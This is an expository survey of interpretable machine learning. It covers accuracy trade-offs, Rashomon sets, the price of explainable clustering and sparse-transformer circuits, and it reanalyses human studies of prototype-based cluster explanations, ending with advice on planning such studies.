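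The formulas also assume that test items are independent, which is wrong if many of them come from the same person. A model that does badly on one person's face will probably get most of that person's 32 photographs wrong, so the 640 photographs contain much less information than 640 unrelated ones. Hong and colleagues simulated datasets with 50 to 200 groups and 100 to 300 items per group. When all items in a group were strongly correlated, intervals that ignored the grouping often contained the true value only 20–40% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. Their corrected intervals, which treat each group as a single unit, came close to 95% but fell slightly short with 50 groups. With only 20 people, even a corrected interval may be too narrow.

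### Subgroups and new conditions

An interpretable model can keep its overall accuracy while becoming less accurate for some people. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 shared items in the earlier example come from a minority group. The interpretable model might be 2 points better on the other 900 items, a gain of 18 correct answers, and 8 points worse on the minority's items, a loss of 8. Overall it is 1 point ahead, so it passes the test that uses a 2-point margin.

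A significance test within the minority group might not detect a loss of accuracy. If the interpretable model alone is right on 6 of the 100 items and the comparison model alone on 14, the 8-point loss is not statistically significant, because the 95% interval runs from about −16.6 to +0.6 points. Establishing non-inferiority for the group takes roughly as many items from it as for a whole population, so researchers have to plan for this when collecting the data. If they can't collect that many, reporting the interval for each group at least shows how uncertain the estimates are.

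Both models also need testing on data from a different source, since one may rely more on accidental features of the original dataset. The ProtoPNets that relied on compression traces were accurate until the traces disappeared. For the pneumonia models, the important change would be in how hospitals treat asthmatic patients, and no existing test set contains patients treated according to the model's advice.

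Labels for new data are often slow or expensive to obtain. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a non-inferiority test that doesn't need them. It estimates the probability that each of a model's predictions is correct, then checks whether the average on the new data is lower than the average on the original test data by more than a set margin. This works only if the estimated probabilities are accurate on the new data, which is hard to know without some labels. The test also compares a model only with its own earlier performance. An interpretable model could pass because it was never very accurate, so showing that it is as accurate as another model still requires comparing the two on labelled examples.

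## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an interpretable model doesn't have to be less accurate than an opaque one, although many researchers assume it does. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful, like a person's age or number of past arrests, she says that simple methods such as logistic regression and short lists of rules are often about as accurate as neural networks or boosted trees. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

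Others think interpretable models do lose accuracy on some data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature, perform worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. Rudin could accept this, since her "often" allows exceptions. The practical disagreement is about how common the exceptions are, and so whether a researcher should try an interpretable model first. Rudin reports that in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

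### The case against a trade-off

Rudin criticizes a chart from DARPA, a US military research agency, that depicts a smooth trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The chart's axes have no scale, and it isn't based on data.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that requires more than 130 factors and that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On the Broward County data, the list's rates of true and false positives were similar to those of COMPAS.

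This suggests that the county could replace COMPAS with little loss, but it doesn't compare simple and complex machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published the formula. Her other evidence is more relevant. She cites studies in which interpretable and standard methods predicted reoffending about equally well. She also describes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

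Rudin's general claim is that there is often "no significant difference" between simple and complex methods. This doesn't show performance retention, since she doesn't name a margin. She also thinks that published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of complex models, both because reviewers reject papers that report small gains and because of the unequal tuning described earlier. But unequal tuning can favour an interpretable model just as easily.

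Rudin argues that a comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out part of the benefit of interpretability. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of which described cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records had come about, and correcting these brought significant improvements. The most accurate models they found were sparse, meaning they used few features. A fair test would also retrain the opaque models on the corrected data, since cleaner data should help them too, but it would still count the corrections as a benefit of interpretability.

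A complicated model can also lose accuracy when people use it. Rudin considers a case where clerks make mistakes in 1% of the entries on a COMPAS form. If the form had 130 entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would have at least one mistake, compared with about 3% if it had only three entries. Many of these mistakes wouldn't change the decision, but a test on clean data would miss the ones that did.

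### Many models that are almost equally good

There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, start from the observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. They call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a family of models F, it is

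R(θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ},

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error that the researcher will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole family that belongs to this set. If the set is large and varied, the argument goes, it probably contains at least one interpretable model.

If the interpretable models were a random sample of m models from a very large family with a Rashomon ratio of r, the probability that at least one of them was in the Rashomon set would be 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. With a ratio of 1%, 459 interpretable models would bring this probability to 99%.

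Real ratios are much smaller. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for decision trees up to seven questions deep, and even the ratios they considered large were about 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰. By the same formula, a researcher would need more than 10³⁹ interpretable models.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is artificial and prove another result under different conditions. Every model in the set must have a simpler model close to it, and models close to each other must have similar errors. If a simple model lies within distance δ of the best model, and the error changes by at most K per unit of distance, the simple model's error is at most Kδ higher than the best model's.

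If these conditions hold for the best model and Kδ is small, an accurate simple model exists however small the Rashomon set is. A larger set provides more such models, which helps a hospital that also wants its model to be fair or to agree with medical knowledge. But it is reasonable to doubt that the conditions hold for photographs, because it is hard to imagine a short list of rules about pixels that comes close to a good classifier.

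Semenova and colleagues looked for evidence in 38 public datasets, using logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Where the Rashomon ratio was large, the five methods performed within about 5 percentage points of one another. Where it was small, they sometimes performed similarly and sometimes very differently. In practice, it helps to run several standard methods first, because if they perform similarly, the slower search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

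However, 5 points is a wide band, because a model 5 points worse would fail with any of the margins discussed in the previous section. The experiment therefore supports the claim "roughly as accurate" but not "no loss".

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for data on crime, health, lending and education. They find that noisier data lead to larger ratios because of how people train models on them. If a new arrest depends partly on chance and on facts missing from the records, a complex model can learn little more than a simple one. Simple models may therefore do well on such data because the data limit every model, and complex models could become more accurate than simple ones with better measurements.

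### The price of explainable clustering

Researchers have proved limits on how much worse a clustering can get when it has to be explainable. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) studies clusters that a small decision tree can describe.

In k-means, the error of a clustering is the sum of the squared distances from the items to their cluster centres, which are averages. K-medians uses the median of each feature as the centre, and its error is the sum of the absolute differences over all features and items. Clusters from either method can depend on all the features at once, which makes them hard to explain.

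A threshold tree asks a series of questions that each compare one feature with a cutoff, such as "Does the recipe contain more than 50 grams of sugar?" A tree with k clusters has k − 1 questions, so a reader never needs more than k − 1 features to see why an item is in its cluster. The *price of explainability* is the largest value, over all possible datasets, of

cost of the best threshold-tree clustering / cost of the best unrestricted clustering.

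A price of 1 would mean that trees never lose anything.

This example uses a construction from Dasgupta and colleagues. The table describes six dishes, where 1 means more of an ingredient than average, 0 means an average amount and −1 means less than average.

| Dish | Garlic | Onion | Pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Curry 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Curry 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salad 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
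| Salad 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Salad 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The best two clusters for k-medians are the curries and the salads. The curries' median is 1 for every ingredient, and each curry differs from it by 1 on a single ingredient, so their distances from the median add up to 3. The salads' distances from their median also add up to 3, for a total of 6.

A tree with two clusters has only one split. Splitting on whether a dish has more garlic than average puts curries 2 and 3 together, at a cost of 2, but leaves curry 1 with the salads, at a cost of 8. The total is 10, and no other single split does better, so the ratio for these dishes is 10/6, or about 1.67. Checking whether the sum of each dish's three numbers is positive would separate the curries from the salads perfectly, but a threshold tree can't combine features.

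With d features instead of three, the same construction gives a ratio of at least 2 − 1/d. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that, for two clusters, one well-chosen question always keeps the k-medians objective within twice the optimum, or the k-means objective within four times the optimum.

More clusters can raise the price. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, greatly improved the upper bounds:

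| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, Dasgupta and colleagues | proportional to k | proportional to k² |
| Upper bound, Gupta and colleagues | 1 + H | proportional to k ln ln k |
| Lower bound | about ln k | proportional to k |

Here H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(k − 1). With ten clusters, a tree can always achieve a k-medians objective of at most about 3.8 times the optimum. The upper and lower bounds for k-medians nearly match for large k, so neither can be improved much. The exact worst-case ratio for k-means was still unknown in 2023.

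Dasgupta and colleagues build their tree from an ordinary clustering. At each step, their program chooses the question that separates the fewest points from their original centres, with at least one centre on each side. It stops when every branch contains only one centre. In an illustration with five clusters, the four questions misplaced 1, 2, 12 and 0 points.

An ordinary decision-tree program can do much worse. Dasgupta and colleagues describe two dense groups of 500 points and two outliers, one far above each group. With three clusters, the outliers should form one and each large group another. A standard program first separates the two large groups, which also separates the outliers. At least one outlier then has to share a cluster with a large group, and the clustering error grows without limit as the outliers move further away.

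Gupta and colleagues analyse a simpler method that picks questions at random from those that separate at least two of the remaining centres. For k-medians, its average cost is at most 1 + H times the original cost. A special case shows the basic reason. Suppose an item is a short distance a from its own centre and a much greater distance D from every other centre, and each centre differs from the item in a different feature. A random question is more likely to separate the item from a distant centre than from a close one. When j other centres remain, the chance that the next question separates the item from its own centre is about a/(jD). The item would then end up about D from its new centre, so this step adds about a/j to the expected cost. Summing over j from 1 to k − 1 gives an extra cost of aH, on top of the original a. Most of the difficulty in the proof is showing that no other arrangement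 is worse.

These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues say that practical datasets often have good threshold trees. A researcher can easily fit both kinds of clustering to a real dataset and report the ratio of their costs. But a higher cost doesn't translate directly into lower accuracy. In the example, the cost rose by two-thirds because one dish out of six was in the wrong cluster.

These bounds also don't account for how readable the tree is. For some datasets, the only good tree is a chain, and a reader may have to follow nine questions to reach the last of ten clusters. The bounds don't apply to the Bayesian Case Model, which doesn't need to separate its clusters with one-feature questions.

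### Tables of data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 benchmark, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets of tables with named features, the kind of data Rudin focuses on. For predicting numbers, the best performers were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, which are additive models of the same general type as Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. For classification, no method consistently performed best, and standard measures of a dataset's complexity were little help in choosing one. A researcher who tries only one interpretable method may therefore attribute a loss of accuracy to interpretability when another interpretable method would have avoided it.

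A ranking of interpretable methods doesn't show how far the best one trails the best opaque model, which has changed since 2018. *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) describes boosted trees as at or near the state of the art on many tables, but cites better results on small datasets from TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions for a new table by using its labelled rows as examples. An interpretable model that matches boosted trees might therefore still be less accurate than TabPFN. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, however, says that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. To settle this for a hospital with a few hundred patients, a researcher would have to test both kinds of model on that hospital's data.

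A simple example illustrates the objection about combinations of features. Suppose a treatment's benefit is 1 if a patient takes exactly one of two drugs and 0 if the patient takes both or neither, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither drug alone makes a difference on average, so the additive model with the smallest squared error predicts 0.5 for everyone. An additive model that also includes pairs of features, as the pneumonia model does, can predict the benefit perfectly. But if there are three drugs, all combinations are equally common, and the benefit is 1 only when a patient takes an odd number of them, including pairs doesn't help either. Real data are rarely this extreme, and a few pairs may capture most of the pattern.

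How much accuracy interpretable models give up also depends on what counts as interpretable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs for pairs of features in explainable boosting machines can be too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. His alternative restricts each graph to a simple bump, an asymmetric bivariate Gaussian. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to additive models with unrestricted pairs. Interpretability requires giving up that last bit of accuracy only if the irregular graphs don't count as interpretable.

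*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) reports better accuracy and interpretability than explainable boosting machines, using boosted trees that split at most twice on the way to a prediction. Because each path involves at most two features, a researcher can rewrite the whole collection as a sum of graphs for single features and pairs, even when there are too many trees to read one by one. Anyone who had classified all boosted trees as black boxes would have counted this result as evidence that opaque models are more accurate.

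### Images and language

Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages for images, but she claims that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy there. Her example is the prototype network that Chen and colleagues developed for classifying birds. According to Rudin, such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks to which the prototypes were added.

That comparison isolates the effect of the prototypes, but it doesn't show that the result matched the best bird classifier of the time, let alone a current one. It also depends on the prototypes explaining the prediction, which Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment gives reason to doubt. If a network relies on something a reader can't see, part of its accuracy comes from what the explanation leaves out. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem, since leakage can keep their accuracy high. A researcher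 who wants to know how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable should measure accuracy after removing the leakage.

The features in language models are even less like anything a person could read in a table. To try to make the network itself easier to follow, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each part of the network connects to few others. They then looked for circuits, small parts of a network that can perform a particular task on their own.

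For each of several simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it able to do that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller, on average, than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the network uses the circuit. They could also make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, but a reader then has more to follow.

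The two kinds of model had a similar loss, so the difference in circuit size doesn't come from comparing a weak model with a strong one. But the sparse model may need a larger network or more training to reach that loss, and a comparison of accuracy wouldn't show the extra computation. Circuit size, like the number of features in a rule list, is also only a stand-in for how well people understand the model.

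*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in a sparse model trained on computer code and in a pair of smaller models, one sparse and one dense. It used Pythia-70m, the smallest of the Pythia models mentioned earlier, as a control. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had their own explanations, far more than in the dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share less informative. If 99% of a model's weights were zero and only a third of the rest had explanations, more than 99% of all its weights would count as interpretable.

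The paper claims only that sparse models keep "some" ability to model language. Commercial language models are much larger than Pythia-70m, so these results don't show that a sparse model could match one. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple conversions between the two at each stage. This could let people keep the dense model and study the sparse one. The sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, and researchers would have to test whether it is faithful.

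### Computation, labels and expertise

An interpretable model can match an opaque one in accuracy and still be more expensive to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, methods that explicitly searched for sparse models took significantly longer to train. The reason is clear from the problem that CORELS solves. It looks for the list of rules with the smallest value of

share of training items misclassified + λ × number of rules.

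If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point. It would leave out a fourth rule that raises accuracy by 0.8 points. That loss results from the researcher's choice of λ, so it shouldn't count as a limit of rule lists in general.

Checking every possible rule list could take too long, even for a fairly small dataset. Older programs therefore add one rule or question at a time and may miss the best combination. Rudin points out that when such a program does badly, nobody can tell whether the model was too simple or the search was too weak. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without checking them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. More computation can therefore recover accuracy that seemed to be lost by keeping the model simple.

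Concept bottleneck models usually carry an added labelling expense, because people must mark the concepts in each training image as well as the final answer. Marking 50 concepts in 10,000 photographs takes 500,000 extra judgements. ProtoPNet needs only the species of each bird, and the Bayesian Case Model and threshold trees need no labels. Comparing a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs ignores this difference, because the same labelling budget could have provided many more photographs for the ordinary classifier.

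Building interpretable models also takes expertise, because somebody has to decide what interpretability means for the problem and construct meaningful features. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers, before an algorithm helped him. She accepts that a black box is much easier to build when the data are clean and complete, but argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

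Rudin suggests that organizations introducing black-box models for such decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. They would then have to try an interpretable model before claiming that accuracy requires a black box. The requirement would need to cover how they tried, since a company selling a black box has little reason to search hard for a good interpretable model.

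## Testing whether people understand clusters

In their NeurIPS paper, Kim, Rudin and Shah used recipes to test whether people understand the clusters that the Bayesian Case Model forms. They showed people the ingredients of a new dish and an explanation of each cluster, then asked which cluster the dish belonged to. The task is a type of forward simulation, since participants had to work out where the model would put the dish.

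### The recipe experiment

Twenty-four people each answered 16 questions, giving 384 answers. Eight questions used explanations from the Bayesian Case Model and eight from LDA. The Bayesian Case Model's explanation was the ingredient list of each cluster's prototype, and LDA's was a list of each topic's most probable ingredients. There were four to six clusters to choose from, so guessing would be right about 17–25% of the time.

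Kim's thesis reproduces one of the questions. The new dish contains peach, flour, egg, sugar, vanilla, cream cheese, sour cream and a few other ingredients. One of the four prototypes, apparently a cheesecake, has crackers, cream cheese, sour cream, egg, sugar, vanilla and pie filling. The other three look like a fruit chutney, a turkey chili and a potato salad.

Participants chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with topics, a statistically significant difference. They took about 32 seconds per question overall, and only about a second (3%) longer with prototypes, so extra time probably doesn't explain the higher accuracy.

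In a questionnaire, participants showed no significant preference for either kind of explanation, although on average they got 6.9 out of eight questions right with prototypes and 5.7 with topics. Kim and her co-authors infer that participants didn't realize they had done better with prototypes. Few people would notice a difference of about one question unless somebody told them which answers were correct. A researcher who had asked only about preferences would have missed the main result.

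### How the design made the comparison fairer

Kim and her co-authors chose recipes because sorting them correctly requires a good explanation of the clusters but no special training. They used a within-subjects design, in which every participant works with both kinds of explanation. The researcher compares each person's two scores, so differences in how much participants know about cooking have less effect on the result.

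Participants may also improve with practice or get tired, so half answered the eight prototype questions first and half answered the eight LDA questions first. Everyone took a five-second break after every four questions.

Balancing the order doesn't stop people from carrying knowledge from one half to the other. The two models apparently found similar clusters, so a participant who had seen a chili prototype might recognize the chili topic a few minutes later. That would raise the LDA score and make the difference look smaller than it is. Using only each person's first eight answers would avoid the problem, but it would leave 12 people in each condition and lose the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

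The lists also had to be equally long, because a longer list gives participants more chances to spot an ingredient from the new dish. Kim and her co-authors showed as many LDA ingredients as there were in the corresponding prototype. This is reasonable, but the prototype's length may not suit LDA. If a prototype has fifteen ingredients and the matching topic has only six typical ones, the other nine on the LDA list may be salt, oil and other ingredients found in many dishes. Someone designing the best display for LDA might have listed only the six.

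Participants didn't see the names of the recipes. A name like "Generic Chili Recipe" would have made the ingredients almost unnecessary, and LDA provides no comparable name. But real items usually have names, which a cook using the model would see, so the experiment may understate how much prototypes help in practice. On the other hand, the screen in Kim's thesis appears to list sixteen kinds of dish, including cheesecake, chili and chutney, which would have made it easier to guess what each cluster was.

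Rerunning LDA until its clusters were recognizable served a similar purpose. If LDA had put chili and brownies in the same cluster, participants would have done badly because the clusters were poor, and the experiment would have been a weak test of the explanations.

Finally, each question needed a correct answer. Kim and an independent analyst assigned the recipes to clusters by hand and agreed on every one. Both models had also put each recipe in the cluster the two people chose. Participants therefore couldn't lose marks because of a debatable label or a mistake by the model.

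### What the participants may have understood

Because the experiment used only recipes on which everyone agreed, participants could answer correctly from their knowledge of food. If the model put a tomato chutney in the pasta cluster because of its garlic, oil and tomato, a participant who understood the model would choose pasta, while one who relied on common sense would choose chutney. The experiment included no such recipes, so it couldn't distinguish understanding the model from common sense. People need to predict a model's mistakes in order to catch them, and the experiment didn't test whether prototypes help them do that.

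Participants might also have matched words. In the question from the thesis, the new dish shares five ingredients with the cheesecake prototype and no more than two with any other. A short program that only counts shared ingredients would choose the right cluster. It would be easy and useful to run such a program on every question. If it matched the participants' scores of about 86% with prototypes and 71% with topics, there would be little reason to credit them with any deeper understanding.

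Participants saw the prototypes without their subspaces, the ingredients marked as important in the model. The gain in accuracy therefore came from the prototypes alone, although the paper's introduction cites the experiment as support for both. Marking the important ingredients might well improve accuracy further by drawing attention to chili powder instead of salt. It could also reduce accuracy if participants ignored an unmarked ingredient that would have identified the dish. The LDA output was also incomplete, since participants apparently saw its top ingredients without their probabilities.

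It is also unclear how much the Bayesian Case Model's choice of prototypes helped participants. A randomly chosen chili recipe might have worked as well as the model's prototype, since its ingredients would also make sense together. Testing this would require a third condition that shows a random recipe from each cluster. A fourth condition could show the most probable recipe under each LDA topic, to test whether people who already use LDA have any reason to switch.

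### Reanalysing the 384 answers

The published percentages correspond to about 165 correct answers out of 192 with prototypes and 137 out of 192 with topics.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 165 | 27 |
| Topics | 137 | 55 |

If the type of explanation made no difference, we would expect 151 correct and 41 wrong answers in each row. Every cell differs from its expected value by 14, so the chi-squared statistic is

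χ² = 2 × 14²/151 + 2 × 14²/41 ≈ 12.16.

The paper reports 12.15. It gives the sample size as 24, but the close match suggests that Kim and her co-authors treated the 384 answers as independent. On that assumption, the p-value is about 0.0005.

Answers from the same person aren't independent. Someone who knows a lot about food will tend to get many questions right, so their sixteenth answer adds less information than a first answer from a new person. In a within-subjects design this advantage mostly cancels out, because it raises both of a person's scores. A bigger problem is that prototypes may help some people much more than others, so the average benefit would depend on which 24 people took part.

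The size of this effect depends on how much people vary, which the published totals don't show. Treating the answers as independent gives the 14.6-point difference a standard error of about 4.1 points. If the true benefit varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would rise to about 5.8 points. The difference would still be significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

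A bigger worry is that the recipes shown with prototypes may have been easier. Kim and her co-authors describe balancing the order of the two blocks, but they don't mention swapping the recipes between conditions, so every participant may have seen the same eight recipes with prototypes and the same other eight with topics. Suppose the difficulty of recipes varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two random sets of eight recipes would then differ in average difficulty with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, however many people were tested. Including this raises the standard error of the result to about 8.4 points and gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +31 points.

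A mixed-effects model handles both issues. If p is the probability that a particular person answers correctly about a particular recipe, one version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + u + r + (b + v + w)x,

where x is 1 for a prototype and 0 for a topic. The constants a and b are the same for everyone, and b is the average benefit of prototypes. The term u is the person's general skill and r is how easy the recipe is. The terms v and w allow the benefit to be larger or smaller for that person and that recipe.

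The model treats each person's u and v as draws from a normal distribution, rather than estimating them freely, and estimates its spread. It does the same for the recipes. If people or recipes vary a lot in how much prototypes help, the interval for b becomes wider. The result then applies to new people and recipes, which is what a researcher usually wants to claim.

From the totals alone, the odds of a correct answer were 165 to 27 with prototypes and 137 to 55 with topics, so prototypes multiplied the odds by about 2.5, which corresponds to a b of about 0.9. A mixed-effects model would probably give a similar estimate but a more realistic interval. A simpler option is to subtract each person's topic score from their prototype score and run a t-test on the 24 differences. This accounts for variation between people, but not between recipes.

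The experiment remains reasonable evidence that prototypes helped these participants with these recipes. The p-value makes the evidence look more general than it is.

### Adding atypical examples

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call the items that prototypes represent badly "criticisms". Their method, MMD-critic, chooses both prototypes and criticisms, and needs only a measure of how similar any two items are.

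The method first picks prototypes that are similar to many items in the data but not to one another. It then calculates, for each remaining item x,

f(x) = average similarity of x to all items − average similarity of x to the prototypes.

A value far from zero means that the prototypes misrepresent how common items like x are. The method selects such items as criticisms, and an extra term in its score makes it less likely to select several that are nearly the same.

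For example, a cluster might contain nine beef chilis, nine bean chilis and two white chilis made with chicken. For simplicity, suppose two chilis have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The best two prototypes are one beef chili and one bean chili. For any other beef or bean chili, f is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05. For a white chili, f is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, so the method picks a white chili as the criticism. A cook who sees it will know that the cluster isn't limited to red chilis.

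Finding the best set of prototypes would take too long with a large dataset, so the program adds them one at a time, always choosing the item that improves the score most. Kim and colleagues explain in slides for a talk that, under certain conditions on the similarities, this method's score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable.

A small pilot study tested the method on people, using photographs of animals. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and one new photograph to assign to a group. Participants answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. The order of the four conditions varied between participants.

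| Shown for each group | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% (38) | 1.31 |
| All images, 100 or more | 56% (33) | 1.86 |

The first three conditions used the same number of images, so criticisms replaced some prototypes. The random-image condition is particularly valuable because the recipe experiment had no equivalent. Participants did better with selected examples than with random ones, which suggests that selection matters. They did no better with all the images than with a few random ones, even though they spent much longer looking.

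However, the paper reports only four participants, and the talk slides list three. Jitkrittum's (2017) reading-group slides, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, include the small number of participants among the open questions about the work. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms has a standard error of about 23 points. This estimate ignores that the same people saw both conditions. The pilot therefore can't show whether criticisms help. Kim and her co-authors call the study preliminary and say they intend to run a larger one.

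In the paper's published reviews (NIPS, 2016, now NeurIPS), one reviewer noted that participants might have done as well with randomly chosen criticisms. A fifth condition, with prototypes and a few random images, would have tested this. Another reviewer wanted a comparison with existing methods for finding outliers, since the method for choosing criticisms looks much like one of them.

The groups also seem to have been existing categories of animal. If so, the pilot tested whether people can learn categories from a few pictures. A model's own clusters may be harder to learn because they needn't follow any distinction people already know.

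### Recent studies of cluster explanations

Later studies have compared examples with rules and keywords, but few have measured understanding as directly as the recipe experiment did. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) describes a method that explains existing clusters with rules about their features. In its small user study, participants rated explanations of clusters in datasets about wine, student evaluations, and crime. They preferred rules from all three rule-based methods to the data point nearest the centre of each cluster. They gave these central examples an average score of only 1.7 and generally found them too complex.

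This doesn't necessarily contradict the recipe experiment. Participants in this study rated the explanations without having to use them, and ratings in the recipe experiment failed to reflect performance. There were also only 36 evaluations. Still, the result is plausible for this kind of data. Most people can picture a dish from its ingredients, but only a specialist would learn much from the chemical measurements of a typical wine. Prototypes probably work best when people can recognize the items, and the central examples in this study had no marked features to help.

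Researchers usually explain a cluster of scientific papers with a list of keywords, and language models can now turn such lists into short titles. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cluster whose keywords include "solar wind", "auroral", "magnetopause" and "substorm". ChatGPT titled it "Magnetospheric physics", which is easier to read than the keywords but less specific.

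Murray and colleagues asked human annotators to compare titles and keywords as cluster labels. The titles performed at or near the level of the keywords, even though they read better. A fluent title can still leave out the detail that separates one cluster from its neighbour, so a study should test whether people can tell neighbouring clusters apart.

In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025), people read some of the documents in a cluster, decide for themselves what the category is, and then apply it to other documents. The task doesn't depend on the model's own explanation, and it is close to what analysts do with a topic model. If people can't find a workable category after reading the documents, a better prototype or title is unlikely to help, because the cluster itself may not make sense.

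A study of a different problem shows why researchers should also include a condition with no explanation. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of how a system chooses recommendations for a group of people, for instance by adding up everyone's ratings or by avoiding whatever anyone dislikes most. Participants received a text explanation, a text with a graph, or nothing. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the system (p = 0.23) or in how well they thought they understood it (p = 0.10). Without the group that received nothing, the researchers might have concluded that text and graphs were equally helpful, when there was no clear evidence that either helped.

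### Planning a study

A good way to test whether people understand what a model's clusters contain is to have them assign new items to clusters. The items should include some that the model places in a surprising cluster, and the researcher can then score each answer against both the model and common sense. Other claims need different tasks, such as intruder tests for whether the items in a cluster belong together, or editing tasks for interactive clustering.

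A condition with no explanation isn't very informative here, because participants can only guess between unnamed clusters. Showing participants a few random members of each cluster is a better control, because it measures what people can work out from the data when the model hasn't chosen the examples. The researcher should also run the word-counting program on the same questions.

Deliberately wrong explanations are another useful control. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked people to predict how an AI system would classify graphs of data over time, with a heat map marking the part that supposedly mattered. The heat map overlapped the truly important part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one level. After a comprehension check, participants completed a training phase that showed them the correct answer after each prediction. They then made test predictions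 without feedback.

A recipe study could copy this by replacing some of each prototype's ingredients with ingredients from another cluster. If participants do as well with the damaged prototypes as with the correct ones, they are probably relying on their own knowledge or on one or two telltale ingredients. Giving each participant only one level of damage prevents them from applying what they learned from a correct prototype to a damaged one.

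The number of participants depends on the size of the benefit the researcher wants to detect. In this example, each person sees 20 recipes, ten with prototypes and ten with topics. The two sets of recipes are swapped for half the participants, so that neither condition gets the easier recipes. The researcher expects 80% accuracy with prototypes and 70% with topics. Planning for a smaller difference than the original experiment's 14.6 points is sensible because small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects.

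If the true benefit also varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance of one person's difference in score is

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/10 + 0.1² = 0.047.

For an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% level, the study needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.047 / 0.1² ≈ 37 people.

This calculation assumes that prototypes help equally with every recipe. If that benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points between recipes, the variance of the final average increases by 0.1²/20 = 0.0005 however many people take part. The number needed then rises to

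N = 0.047 / ((0.1/2.8)² − 0.0005) ≈ 61 people.

By the same reasoning, a study with only ten recipes, five in each condition, would need about 305 people. With forty recipes it would need 28, and each would need about 21 minutes at 32 seconds per question. Writing more questions is therefore often better than recruiting more participants. The standard deviations in this example are guesses, so a researcher should estimate them from a pilot study or try several values.

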